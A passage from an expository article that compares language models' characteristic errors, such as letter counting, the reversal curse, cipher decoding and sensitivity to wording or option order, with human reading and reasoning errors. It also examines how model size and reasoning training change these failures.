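People also miscount letters they can see. Schindler (1978), in *The effect of prose context on visual search for letters*, cites a well-known sentence that begins "Finished files are the result of years of scientific study" and ends "with the experience of many years". The sentence contains six f's, but most people find only four or five. They tend to miss the ones in "of".

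Schindler had 200 students circle every occurrence of a letter in ten short passages. In ordinary prose they missed 13.65% of the letters in grammatical words such as "the" and "of", and 2.83% of those in other words. When a word contained the letter twice, they missed the second one more often than the first. Only 15 of their 3,569 errors involved circling a wrong letter. Language models also count a letter less accurately the more often it occurs, and their answers tend to be too low, so this part of their difficulty may not be inhuman.

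Psychologists' explanation sounds a lot like tokenization. According to Greenberg, Healy and colleagues (2004), readers recognize a very familiar word as a unit and move on before they have finished processing its letters. The letters are easier to find when anything breaks up the unit, such as a misspelling, an unusual font, or spaces or asterisks between the letters. Separating the letters also helps models count them, though only a little.

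But the human errors depend on variables that have little to do with tokenization, such as whether a letter is pronounced. Corcoran (1967), in *Acoustic Factor in Proof Reading*, found that people crossing out every "e" missed 32% of those in "the" but only 4% of pronounced "e"s, and that they missed silent "e"s more often than pronounced ones. The effect also occurs when people listen to a text. Laplante, Geraghty and colleagues (2023), in *Aural and Written Language Elicit the Same Processes*, had French speakers either read a text and circle a letter or listen to it and press a key when they heard a sound. Both groups missed more targets in frequent words and in grammatical words, and the listeners missed more overall.

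Paying more attention does not reliably remove the error. Schindler told half the students to ignore the meaning and search letter by letter. This made no significant difference, although a memory test suggests that they still read the words. *Mind wandering in text comprehension under dual-task conditions* reports that people find more letters when their minds are on the task, but the gap between common grammatical words and other words stays the same size. However, Greenberg and colleagues report that the effect disappears when people see a word by itself, with no surrounding words to speed up their reading.

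This distinguishes people from models more clearly than the error rates do. "How many r's are in strawberry?" is about a single word, and the human effect disappears with single words. A person who doubts the answer can look at the letters again, whereas a model has to retrieve the spelling from its weights and write it out. People therefore make comparable letter errors in running text, but not about one word that they can examine for as long as they like.

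Errors that depend on how a tokenizer groups digits have no human counterpart, and neither do glitch tokens. Someone who has never seen the word "fortawesome" can still copy it and count its letters.

### Seeing the likelier word

When GPT-4 decoded "owl" as "own", it replaced the right word with a more probable one, and human readers do much the same. Adrian Staub, Sophia Dodge and Andrew Cohen studied how people read sentences with a missing or doubled word, as the Psychonomic Society's *Seeing not just any evil* describes. People often failed to notice the error when the word was short, such as "of" or "to". When they missed it, their eye movements showed no sign of disruption, according to *Spanish Readers Skip Articles Regardless of Gender and Number Agreement*.

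One explanation is that readers treat the page as a noisy signal and infer what the writer meant, which is the same Bayesian argument that McCoy and colleagues apply to models. Readers may correct errors without noticing, and proofreaders know that rereading a page usually reveals more errors.

Expectations can also sharpen perception. Although familiar words hide letters from people reading for meaning, people who only glimpse a letter identify it better inside a word than inside a meaningless string. This is called the word superiority effect. Peterzell, Sinclair and colleagues (1990), in *Identification of letters in the predesignated target paradigm*, found it for the word "the". They asked people to identify the middle letter of "tee", "the", "tie" or "toe", and of jumbled strings such as "eht". All four letters make a word between "t" and "e", so people could not work out the letter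 from its neighbors.

People let plausibility affect their reasoning too. One invalid argument is that all flowers need water, roses need water, and so roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but does not follow, as becomes obvious if we replace roses with dogs. In a 1983 study, Jonathan Evans and colleagues found that people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, compared with 10% of those with unbelievable ones. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* cites work by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues, who found that content influences reasoning in people and language models in much the same way.

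Of these failures, sensitivity to output probability therefore has the closest human counterpart, and the effect of belief on people's logical reasoning is as large as many of the effects in models. But a proofreader who checks the doubtful word directly can see that it is "owl", while GPT-4 sometimes decoded every letter correctly and still gave a different word as its answer. A person in a hurry might do the same, but would have little trouble copying four letters if told to copy exactly.

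### Survey questions and typos

Pollsters have long known that the wording and order of a question can change people's answers, so sensitivity to such changes is not in itself inhuman. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested whether models are sensitive to the same things. They started from opinion questions that the Pew Research Center had put to Americans and made five kinds of change that earlier research had found to shift human answers:

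| Change | Usual effect on people |
|---|---|
| Ask people whether they agree with a statement | They tend to agree |
| Ask whether to "forbid" something instead of "not allow" it | They answer differently, though the result would be the same |
| Reverse the order of the options | In written surveys, they favor options near the top |
| Add "don't know" to a scale that has a middle option | People without a view spread over both |
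| Remove the middle option | They move to the mild options on either side |

The researchers also made three changes that should not affect people's answers. They replaced occasional letters with wrong ones, swapped two letters inside each longer word ("tihnk" for "think"), or shuffled all the letters of a word except the first and last ("pvarite citziens"). This gave 2,578 pairs of original and altered questions. Nine versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 answered each question 50 times, and the researchers tested whether the relevant answers became more or less common.

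No model shifted in the human direction for all five biases, and typos significantly changed every model's answers. The largest plain Llama 2 came closest to people, but typos still changed its answers to questions testing three of the five biases. Chat training made models less sensitive to the changes that affect people and more sensitive to typos. Where typos significantly affected both a plain model and its chat version, the effect was on average 81% larger in the chat version.

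People with firm opinions are also harder to sway, but in seven of the nine models, uncertainty about the original question did not predict how much the answers shifted. This seems at odds with Ok and colleagues' finding that models change their answers to exam questions mainly when two options are nearly tied. However, the studies measured uncertainty differently, and opinion questions have no right answer to keep a model's answers stable.

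Tjuatja and colleagues did not give the altered questions to people, so their comparison is indirect and relies on the direction of effects in earlier research. Their source for typos is about recognizing words. It is good evidence that people can read "tihnk", but weaker evidence that they would give the same answers to a survey full of such words. The printed formula for option order also seems to count a preference for the first option as a negative effect, although the paper describes positive effects as human-like, so the results for that bias are hard to interpret.

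The models are also old. In 2025 Jens Rupprecht and colleagues ran a similar test with nine newer models and questions from the World Values Survey. Larger models were generally steadier, but rewording affected all of them. All nine also favored the last option to some degree, whereas people filling in a written form tend to favor the first. But on exam questions, GPT-6.1 Sol changed its answers no more often when the options were reordered than when the question was repeated unchanged.

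People and models are both sensitive to order and wording, but often to different changes. Typos and colons affect models, but researchers have not established similar effects in people.

### Noise, images and scrambled text

In an early comparison of models with people, Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick found that models did well with irrelevant instructions and assumed that people would not. According to Tjuatja and colleagues, a follow-up study by Webson and Pavlick found that people also ignored irrelevant instructions and worked out the task from the examples. Unlike the models, though, people followed misleading instructions.

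Gibberish is harder to test, and the closest evidence comes from images. A program can alter a photograph so slightly that it looks the same to a person, yet an image classifier confidently names the wrong object. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed people altered photographs for less than a tenth of a second and found that their answers shifted towards the machine's mistake. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, when neither looked like one. People agreed with the machine somewhat more often than the 50% expected by chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

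The effect on people is real but tiny. It appears only as an average over many forced choices, and nobody who looks at the photograph believes it shows a cat. The classifier, by contrast, can change its answer from one object to another on a single picture.

No string of words is known to have even this much effect on a reader. Such a string would be hard to find because a reader can see every swapped letter and dismiss the result as nonsense, so text has no equivalent of changing a pixel by 2 steps. Nobody can run the search on a human reader either, but researchers could find strings with a model and then show them to people, as they did with images. Readers might guess the model's output better than chance, because many strings contain recognizable keywords, but they would be solving a puzzle, whereas the model writes the chosen sentence without being asked to guess.

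People struggle more than GPT-4 with badly scrambled text. They can read "Ovearll, do you tihnk", where the first and last letters stay in place, but they read "Od oyu hnkti" much more slowly. When Qi Cao and colleagues (2023) scrambled all the letters within every word and asked GPT-4 to restore the sentences, it removed about 95% of the differences from the originals. A person can also restore the sentences, but has to solve them as anagrams, one word at a time.

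## What larger models and reasoning training change

Many language models now work through a problem before they answer, much as a person who doubts a letter count might spell the word out and count again. These models make far fewer of these errors than GPT-3 or GPT-4 did. But newer models often also have more weights and more training text, and reasoning training has taught them to use a chain of thought well. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5 doesn't separate the effects of these changes. Better evidence comes from comparing different sizes of the same model, and from testing one model with its thinking switched on and off.

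### More weights and more text

Making a model larger does little to help it reverse a fact it has read in only one order. All four sizes of GPT-3 failed to reverse the facts about invented celebrities, and Qwen-3.5 still did badly on similar tests in 2026.

Models do much better with facts from ordinary text. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One was that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Direct questions asked for the name that came later in the article (the club), and reverse questions asked for the earlier one (the band). The researchers first checked whether a model had stored each fact by giving it the article up to the missing name and having it fill in the name. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, GPT-5 could answer direct questions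 about 82.9% of the facts it had stored and reverse questions about 74%.

A 9-point gap is small next to GPT-3's complete failure, but the facts about each invented celebrity were stated in only one order, while the web presumably states many Wikipedia facts in both. The improvement may come from the training text rather than a new ability to reverse facts.

Calderon and colleagues also argue that size helps models store facts more than it helps them recall facts. Between the 1-billion-weight and 27-billion-weight versions of Gemma 3, the share of facts that the model had not stored fell from 85% to 23%, while the share it had stored but could not reliably recall grew, peaking at 40% when the models answered without thinking. Some of that growth is arithmetic, because a model that has stored only 15% of the facts cannot fail to recall more than 15%.

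Spelling shows nearly the opposite pattern. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read a word's letters from the vectors of its own tokens. Each word appeared in a sentence that asked nothing about it, such as "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence". In all 16 open models they tested, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, the probes could identify the first, last and most frequent letters better than a guess based on simple properties of the word, but they did not reliably do better on larger models. When the prompt asked for the last letter, probes could also read it at the position where the model answers, and there they did do better as models grew. They could read less about the last letter from the answer position than from the word's own tokens in Qwen3-0.6B, but more in Phi-4, which has 14 billion weights.

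Larger models seem to encode little more information about a word's letters than smaller ones, but they make more of it available where it is needed. This increase occurred only in the later layers. Acharya and colleagues do not know whether those layers compute something new or just rearrange the information, and they measured internal vectors rather than task scores. However, the signal barely changed with model size when the prompt asked how many different letters a word has.

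Scores on simple tasks rise with model size. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3.5 on giving the length of a word or random string without thinking. With four worked examples in the prompt, the version with 2 billion weights got 69.8% right, the one with 9 billion 88.0%, and the one with 27 billion 95.8%. On a harder task, copying out the text between two numbered character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words, the two larger versions both scored 0.5%. The best of the eight models tested, GPT-OSS-20B, scored 6.75%. This suggests that making a model larger does not give it a dependable way to count, though the failure is not an inhuman one, since few people could count to the 1,500th character without losing their place.

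The evidence on the other failures is mixed. The larger version of Llama 3.1 had fewer glitch tokens than the smaller one, but Qwen3.8-27B still had many in 2026. Neither sensitivity to digit grouping nor sensitivity to format fell steadily from weaker models to stronger ones. The order of the options had no measurable effect on GPT-6.1 Sol.

### What writing first can and cannot do

A chain of thought helps with letters because a model that spells a word out gives each letter its own token. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The First Impression Problem*, measured how much this helps three reasoning models. To get a model's first guess, they closed its chain of thought before it had written any reasoning. They did this 64 times for each question and took the most common answer. The questions, written in Chinese, asked how often a letter occurs in a word:

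| Model | First guess | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.8% | 99.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 36.8% | 92.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 17.3% | 73.3% |

Both columns use the same weights, so the improvement comes from the reasoning the models write before they answer. The comparison may slightly overstate the improvement, because these models were trained to reason first and have had little training in answering without it.

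A chain of thought can help a model recall facts by moving them from its weights into its context. Thinking raised GPT-5's score by 12 points on direct questions and 19 points on reverse questions, which cut the gap between them from 9 points to 2, even though the questions required no calculation or long deduction. Thinking also made the models' answers more consistent, so the gains did not come from trying more varied guesses. In models trained to think, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not otherwise recall, compared with at most 20% of the facts it had not stored. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model find what it already knows.

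They also conclude that models learn the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it in reverse. Their evidence is that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from several options. But as with the invented celebrities, a model could check each option by recalling facts only forwards. Thinking may work in a similar way. Asked which band first played at the Boardwalk, a model could think of bands from Manchester, recall where each one first played, and stop at Oasis.

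If this is how thinking helps, it should fail when nothing in the question leads the model to the right candidate. A model asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son has few clues that point to Tom Cruise, unless it has also read the fact in that order. For an invented composer who appears in 30 short documents, it may have none. However long the model reasons, it must retrieve the name from its weights before attention can use it. Glitch tokens pose a similar problem, because a model that never learned how a token is spelled cannot write out its letters.

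Many chatbots also vary how much they reason from one question to the next, so a short question about a common word may get an immediate answer without the benefit of a chain of thought. According to Gülen (2025), ChatGPT still counted two r's in "strawberry" in December 2025, when it ran on GPT-5.2, a model capable of reasoning.

Thinking does not always improve the answer, either. Larni and colleagues had Qwen3.6-27B decide whether strings were palindromes, which read the same in both directions:

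| Worked examples in the prompt | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| One | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| Four | 95.2% | 88.6% |

When the model was given four examples, thinking barely changed its accuracy on non-palindromes but reduced the share of real palindromes it recognized from 91% to 77%. The examples gave answers without reasoning, which may have led the model to reason less carefully, but that would not explain why it did better without thinking. In Gemma 4 31B, thinking made almost no difference on this and three other tasks. Larni and colleagues also found that thinking reduced but did not eliminate errors in giving the length of English words. For words split into six or more tokens, accuracy was 46% without thinking and 75% with it, compared with 98% and 100% for single-token words. Words with more tokens are usually longer, so tokenization may not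 explain the whole difference.

### The cipher tests on o1

If models favor probable text because they are trained on next-token prediction, training them to reach correct answers might remove that tendency. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, using a preview version of o1 that OpenAI released in September 2024. They reused the questions they had given GPT-4 and other models, but left out the tasks with the most examples because o1 was expensive to run.

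The model did better on probable answers in all four tasks that varied the answer's probability: decoding a shift cipher, translating Pig Latin, swapping articles and reversing a list. These are the results for the cipher:

| Model | Most probable answers | Least probable answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, answering at once | 51% | 13% |
| o1 | 92% | 47% |

Reasoning made o1 far more accurate than GPT-4 on both kinds of message, but the gap in accuracy between the two kinds grew from 38 points for GPT-4 to 45 for o1.

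On rare tasks, o1 improved much more. The researchers tested a common and a rare version of each of five tasks, and o1 scored about the same on both. When forming acronyms, it scored 100% using the first letters of words and 99.9% using the second letters, compared with 76% and 3% for GPT-4.

Scores this close to 100% leave no room for a difference to appear, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. In the first, every word in a list to be sorted began with "i", which forced the model to compare later letters. o1 did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order on these lists. In the second, they compared the common cipher shift of 13 with the rare shift of 12. o1 decoded both about equally well when the message was an ordinary sentence, but did better with the shift of 13 when the message was less probable.

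The length of the chain of thought is another measure of difficulty. OpenAI kept the text of o1's reasoning hidden but reported how many tokens it contained. On all four tasks, o1 tended to use more tokens when the right answer was improbable. It also used far more tokens for the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks than for the common ones, even though its accuracy on the two was nearly identical. For the other three pairs of tasks, it used about the same number of tokens for both versions.

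The Bayesian argument from the original study can explain why accuracy rises while the gap remains. In the example with "owl" and "own", the model gave the coded letters a probability of 0.001 if the word was "own", which was enough for the wrong word to win. Suppose reasoning makes the model a hundred times more certain of the cipher, so this figure falls to 0.00001. The products are then 0.3 × 0.00001 = 0.000003 for "own" and 0.00001 × 0.9 = 0.000009 for "owl", and the right word wins. But if the right word were ten times less probable as text, its product would be only 0.0000009, and "own" would win again. Greater certainty lets the model decode less probable words correctly, but it will still get sufficiently improbable ones wrong.

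McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways the effect could survive reasoning training. The model generates its chain of thought as text, so it may write probable words in place of correct ones in some steps, as GPT-4 did when it decoded words letter by letter. Or the model may weigh several lines of reasoning and favor the one that ends in a more plausible answer. They could not tell which applies to o1 because they could not read its reasoning.

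### First guesses that survive the reasoning

DeepSeek-R1's public chains of thought show that the model can question a correct answer when its first guess was wrong. When Dang and colleagues forced it to count the r's in "strawberry" without reasoning, it answered two. When it reasoned, it spelled the word and counted three, but then wrote "Wait" and questioned the result.

The same pattern appeared in all three models tested, on letter counting, logic puzzles and competition mathematics. The researchers split the questions in half by how far the first guess was from the final answer, and the chains of thought were 21% to 43% longer in the half with the larger differences. Harder questions could have caused both the bad guesses and the long reasoning, but within each task the models took about the same number of tokens in both halves to reach their first worked-out answer. The extra text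 came afterwards, while the models were rechecking that answer.

Two experiments on the smallest model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, support a causal link. In one, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the context as soon as the model reached an answer. The remaining reasoning became 31% to 54% shorter. Accuracy fell by less than a percentage point in letter counting and rose from 36.7% to 46.7% on the 2025 questions from a mathematics competition, though that rise amounts to only three more correct answers out of 30. The question apparently affected whether the model continued reasoning, since the model's attention to it rose to more than four times the usual level just before words such as "wait".

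The other experiment changed the model's first guess. The researchers chose letter-counting questions on which this guess was close to the final answer, then fine-tuned the model on false statements about the words in those questions. Its chains of thought were 455 tokens long, compared with 356 for a model trained on false statements about other words, and its accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 89.5%. Teaching the model correct counts for words it had guessed badly shortened its reasoning and raised its accuracy from 67.0% to 76.6%. A first guess can therefore affect both the final answer and the length of the reasoning. This could also explain why o1 used more tokens on improbable answers, since its first guess would presumably be a more probable one.

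More recent models have a related problem with patterns in images and code. In *Pattern over Pixels*, Nguyen, Chaparro and Mastropaolo (2026) took web pages with a row or stack of similar elements and changed the size of one. They gave the models a screenshot and the page's code, with that element's size left blank, and asked for the missing value. The other elements were all set to 100%, so a model that followed the pattern instead of the picture would answer 100%.

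In late March 2026, four of the five commercial models tested gave the value that fit the pattern for 69% to 88% of the resized boxes. The fifth, OpenAI's Codex-5.3, did so for 26%. Changes in text size were harder to see, and for these Codex-5.3 followed the pattern 71% of the time. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated a box's width at 118%, rounded it to the correct 120%, and then answered 100% because that fit the pattern.

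Answers that followed more reasoning were less likely to repeat the pattern. ChatGPT-5.3 used no reasoning tokens on 806 of 1,440 screenshots, and it answered "100%" on 93.2% of those. It gave that answer 40.8% of the time when it used about 64 reasoning tokens and 39.7% of the time when it used about 149. Accuracy was 21.3% at both lengths, so the model often gave a different answer that was still wrong.

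These figures do not prove that reasoning made the model less likely to follow the pattern. ChatGPT-5.3 varied how long it reasoned, so it may have reasoned more on pages where the odd element was easier to see. Unlike deciphering a message, the task also requires accurate visual perception. Still, the Sonnet example suggests that a model can work out the right answer and then give a wrong one, as GPT-4 sometimes did with ciphers.

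### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

Reasoning models can also react to irrelevant text, though the best-known result is weaker than it sounds. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) added one of three sentences to 225 mathematics problems: general advice about saving money, the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives, or a question about whether the answer could be around 175. They report that DeepSeek-R1's error rate tripled, from 1.5% to 4.5%.

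The 4.5% figure counts a problem as a failure if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, so the model had three chances to fail instead of one. If the sentences had no effect and DeepSeek-R1 made random errors 1.5% of the time, it would still fail at least once in three independent attempts 4.4% of the time (1 − 0.985³). Its errors probably are not independent, since some problems are harder than others, but the combined figure is still hard to interpret.

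On its own, the advice about saving raised DeepSeek-R1's error rate to 1.7 times its usual level. The suggested answer raised it to 2.0 times, and the cat fact left it unchanged. The cat result contradicts the paper's summary, which says that the cat sentence more than doubles the chance of an error. In a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the cat sentence raised the error rate by about a quarter. The suggested answer, 175, had the largest effect on DeepSeek-R1, but being misled by it is the least clearly inhuman of these failures, because a person might also give it some thought.

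The added sentences may have slowed the models more than they reduced their accuracy. Rajeev and colleagues found that responses grew to more than 1.5 times their original length in 28% of cases for DeepSeek-R1, 26% for OpenAI's o1 and 17% for o3-mini. Some of these increases would occur without any added sentence, because a reasoning model rarely produces the same chain of thought twice.

### Patches and cures

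A model can stop making a famous error without losing the underlying weakness. TechRadar found that GPT-5.5 passed the "strawberry" test in April 2026 but failed on "cranberry". OpenAI may have trained the model on the famous question, or the model may have learned the answer from the many web pages about it. Either would be a patch for particular cases, whereas a cure would stop accuracy from depending on the variable behind the errors and so should work equally well on words that aren't well-known tests. In June 2026, Yank-Jacobs reported that Google's AI search summaries still found p's in "Google".

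Letting a model run a program helps much more, because the program's result does not depend on tokens or on how natural the answer sounds. But the model has to recognize that it needs the program, and if it cannot copy a glitch token correctly, it may give the program the wrong string. Running a program also does not supply a missing fact, such as who someone's mother is, although a web search could bring it into the context.

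Some changes to training come closer to fixing these failures. Training on text that states facts in both orders, or training the model to fill in blanks, can largely remove the reversal curse, but the training has to cover both directions of each fact. Rabe and colleagues built spelling into the token vectors, which addresses one cause of letter errors, but their small model still miscounted most of the time.

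A good test of whether a failure is cured is to repeat the original experiment with new examples and see whether the variable still matters. By that standard, the three changes have had quite different effects:

| Failure | More weights and text | Chain of thought | Models with reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal curse | Stays for facts read in one order | Shrinks for Wikipedia facts (GPT-5) | Stays for newly taught facts (Qwen-3.5, 2026) |
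| Counting letters | Shrinks | Almost disappears (DeepSeek-R1) | Shrinks, but "cranberry" still failed (GPT-5.5, April 2026) |
| Adding split numbers | Shrinks unevenly | Shrinks if the model regroups the digits (GPT-3.5) | Stays in long sums answered at once (GPT-5) |
| Glitch tokens | Shrinks | Unlikely to help if the spelling is missing | Stays (Qwen3.8-27B, 2026) |
| Seahorse emoji | Unclear | Unclear | Disappears in some models (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
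| Output probability | Stays (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | Accuracy rises, gap stays (GPT-4) | Accuracy rises, gap stays (o1, 2024) |
| Gibberish and irrelevant text | Stays (evil twins on GPT-4) | Unclear | Some added sentences raise errors (DeepSeek-R1, 2025) |
| Format sensitivity | Uneven | Shrinks when the model can write a full reply | Stays when replies are very short (Gemma 4 31B, 2026) |
| Order sensitivity | Usually shrinks | Shrinks when the passage comes last (Gemini 3 Flash) | No measurable effect of option order in GPT-6.1 Sol, a small one in GPT-6 Luna (2026) |

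## What the failures have in common and what can be inferred from them

Researchers have traced most of these failures to one of four causes: the objective of predicting the next token, the encoding of text as tokens, causal attention, and inputs that training hardly covered. The best evidence comes from experiments that remove a suspected cause and check whether the errors go away:

| Suspected cause | Failure | What researchers changed | Result |
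|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction objective | Reversal curse | Trained GLM to fill in blanks | Reverse questions rose from 0% to 74% or 88%, depending on model size |
| Token encoding | Adding numbers | Inserted commas to regroup the digits | GPT-3.5 rose from 75.6% to 97.8% |
| Token encoding | Counting letters | Gave Llama 3.1 8B one letter per token | Accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5% |
| Causal attention | Passage after the options | Gave the options vectors from a run with the passage first | Recovered 6.0 of the 14.7 points lost |
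| Gaps in training | Glitch tokens | Swapped them for familiar tokens | Fixed 85% |
| Gaps in training | Format sensitivity | Varied the separators in training | No improvement |

### Where the causes fit and where they don't

The prediction objective accounts for two failures that look unrelated, the reversal curse and the preference for likely answers. It may also explain why models track line lengths better than letter counts.

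But these errors come from different aspects of the training objective. The reversal curse depends on which tokens the model has to produce, whereas a preference for likely text would probably arise in any system that learns the statistics of text.

The reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to infer "B is A", does not seem to come from causal attention. Left-to-right models can overcome it when trained on reversed text, and models trained to fill in blanks still have it if the blank never falls on A.

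Tokenization explains errors with digits much better than errors with letters, since models also miscount lists in which every item is visible. Causal attention explains part of the loss when a passage comes last. None of the four causes explains well why one model prefers option A and another prefers option D.

Gaps in training are the hardest cause to establish, because almost any error could be attributed to one. The explanation is convincing for glitch tokens, since models can handle the same text when it is split into familiar tokens, but less convincing for gibberish prompts, which may work because of how models process all text.

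Song and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings is another source of bias, because the raters are biased themselves. This could explain some human-like errors, but probably not chat models' increased sensitivity to typos, since people read through most typos easily.

### Information that is present but unused

In several of these failures, the model has the information it needs, but its answer doesn't reflect it. The weakest evidence for this comes from probes, which found the right letter counts, list lengths and carries inside models that gave wrong answers. The evidence is stronger when the model produces the information itself, as DeepSeek-R1 did when it counted letters almost perfectly after reasoning.

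The strongest evidence comes from experiments that supplied the missing information where the model needed it. Qwen3-4B added more accurately when researchers gave it the correct carries. When a passage came after the answer options, models could repeat the options but had encoded them without information from the passage. Replacing the options' vectors recovered part of the lost accuracy.

A model can also fail to use a method that it can describe. A forum post, *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, describes a sliding puzzle in which named pieces on a three-by-three grid must reach a target arrangement in as few moves as possible. Claude 3.7 made illegal moves and lost track of pieces. GPT-4.5 claimed that its 30-move solution was minimal, but the shortest that an online solver found had 15 moves. People also struggle to find the shortest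 solution, but they would easily notice a missing piece. When first asked how to solve such puzzles in general, Claude described a suitable algorithm. Given the same puzzle next, it wrote a program that found a 15-move solution.

The structure of a forward pass may explain some of these cases. Each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so if a model retrieves a fact in a late layer, few layers remain that can use it. If the model writes the fact down, it is available to the first layer on the next pass. But this structure can't be the whole explanation, because the small Qwen model had letter counts in its early layers and still answered "1". Training may have done little to make its later layers use those counts.

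Song and colleagues describe a related weakness in inhibitory control, the ability to suppress a habitual response when the situation calls for another. They report that models often stick to learned patterns after the context has changed. This fairly describes a model that answers "1" for every word, but it does not explain the mechanism.

The reversal curse fits this pattern only partly. Models can reverse a fact that appears in their context, so they have the skill. But a fact learned in one order during training is stored in the weights only in a form that the model can't use to answer the reverse question.

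Other failures don't fit this pattern at all. A model that never learned how a glitch token is spelled has no spelling to retrieve, and a model that treats the nonexistent seahorse emoji as real has the wrong information. When gibberish or a change of format causes a failure, by contrast, the model is responding to something it should have ignored.

### Do the errors show a lack of understanding?

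Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, thinks the failures have something in common. *LLMs are not like you and me—and never will be* argues that language models never learn proper models of the world and produce text by an elaborate form of autocompletion. In one of its examples, GPT-5 was asked for all British prime ministers whose commonly used name contains an "r", and it left out Tony Blair, Winston Churchill and Keir Starmer, among others. Marcus concludes that GPT-5 was putting words together without consulting even an elementary model of British political history.

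This example is weaker evidence than it seems because the question also tests spelling. A model could be able to list every prime minister and still fail to detect the "r" in "Blair". The evidence would be stronger if GPT-5 had also left these names out of a plain list of prime ministers.

The inhuman failures support Marcus's claim that models don't think as people do. No person finds 51-digit numbers easier to add than 50-digit ones. But the failures don't show that language models have no internal model of anything. Claude 3.5 Haiku's running estimate of the line length, for example, is a very simple model of a page. This estimate is more than a memorized sequence of words, though it doesn't show that Haiku understands politics or economics.

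The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell takes a position between these views. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes AI as an "alien" intelligence that learns and reasons very differently from people. But she considers it creative that an AI solved Paul Erdős's unit distance problem by bringing together two areas of mathematics. So a model can reason unlike people and still reach results that are new to them.

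The sliding puzzle post makes a more careful argument than Marcus does, based on generalization. It grants that training could easily teach a model any of the failed tasks, but argues that a model that needs such training for tasks this simple will probably not cope with real novelty. For the same reason, later models' success on the same tests would carry no weight.

It is reasonable to discount success on a published example, as "strawberry" and "cranberry" show. But anyone who counts failures as evidence for a view should also say which successes would count against it. New examples of the same kind would be a fair test, and on such examples some failures have become less common in recent models while others have not.

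### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge behind an ability, from performance, what someone does with it on a given occasion. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Chaz Firestone argues that researchers should apply this distinction to machines, as psychologists already do with infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support.

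Firestone draws three guidelines from earlier research, most of it on image recognition:

- **Give machines human limits.** When researchers made image classifiers look through a model of the human retina, the alterations needed to fool them also became visible to people.
- **Give people machine limits.** Some classifiers see a familiar object, such as a crossword puzzle, in what looks like visual noise. But the classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, they agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.
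- **Fit the task to each.** People and machines may need different materials for a test to measure the same ability in both.

A difference that survives such adjustments is more likely to be a deep one. Firestone's example is a study in which nine image-recognition networks learned to tell whether one shape was inside another, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. People find the same-different task trivial, and neither poor eyesight nor a restricted set of answers could explain the gap.

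By this standard, several failures of language models look like problems of performance. Much of the format sensitivity disappeared when grading improved, much of the miscounting when the model could spell the word first, and most glitch-token errors when the same text was split into different tokens. Models receive tokens rather than letters, so requiring an immediate letter count is a harsh test of whether they can count.

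The evidence for the reversal curse held up much better under a gentler test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model unable to answer in the required form may still show competence in the probabilities it assigns to different continuations. Berglund and colleagues checked these probabilities and found no preference for the correct name, so the required form of the answer did not explain the failure.

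The cipher results are harder to classify. GPT-4 did the equivalent arithmetic almost perfectly with numbers, so it had most of the competence it needed. Yet the preference for likely text also affected o1, which could reason at length before answering. A performance problem that persists even with such reasoning matters as much to a user as missing knowledge.

The distinction could also excuse any failure, since one can always imagine an easier test that the model would have passed. To avoid this, researchers have to name the constraint and then remove it. They should be equally suspicious of success. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested models on 480 colored-grid puzzles. The solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 solved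 77.1% when given the grids as text, slightly more than the 73.0% that people solved from pictures. Given pictures and no programming tools, o3 solved only 5.6%.

Beger and colleagues also asked the models to state each puzzle's rule in words. When the puzzles were presented as text, the models' rules often worked on the examples without using the concept that the puzzle was about. When they were presented as pictures, many of the rules captured the right concept even though the final grid was wrong. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' ability at this kind of abstraction with text and understated it with pictures.

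### Regularities that people don't perceive

Some apparent errors may come from real patterns in the data that people cannot perceive. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested this with images in 2019. They altered photographs imperceptibly to make a classifier name the wrong object, then labelled each photograph with that wrong name. A new classifier trained on these pictures did far better than chance on ordinary photographs, although its training labels looked wrong to any person. The alterations must have contained patterns that really are correlated with the named objects. In 2020 the philosopher Cameron Buckner pointed out that such patterns might still be artefacts of how networks process images, and argued that we need to settle this before deciding whether relying on them is a mistake.

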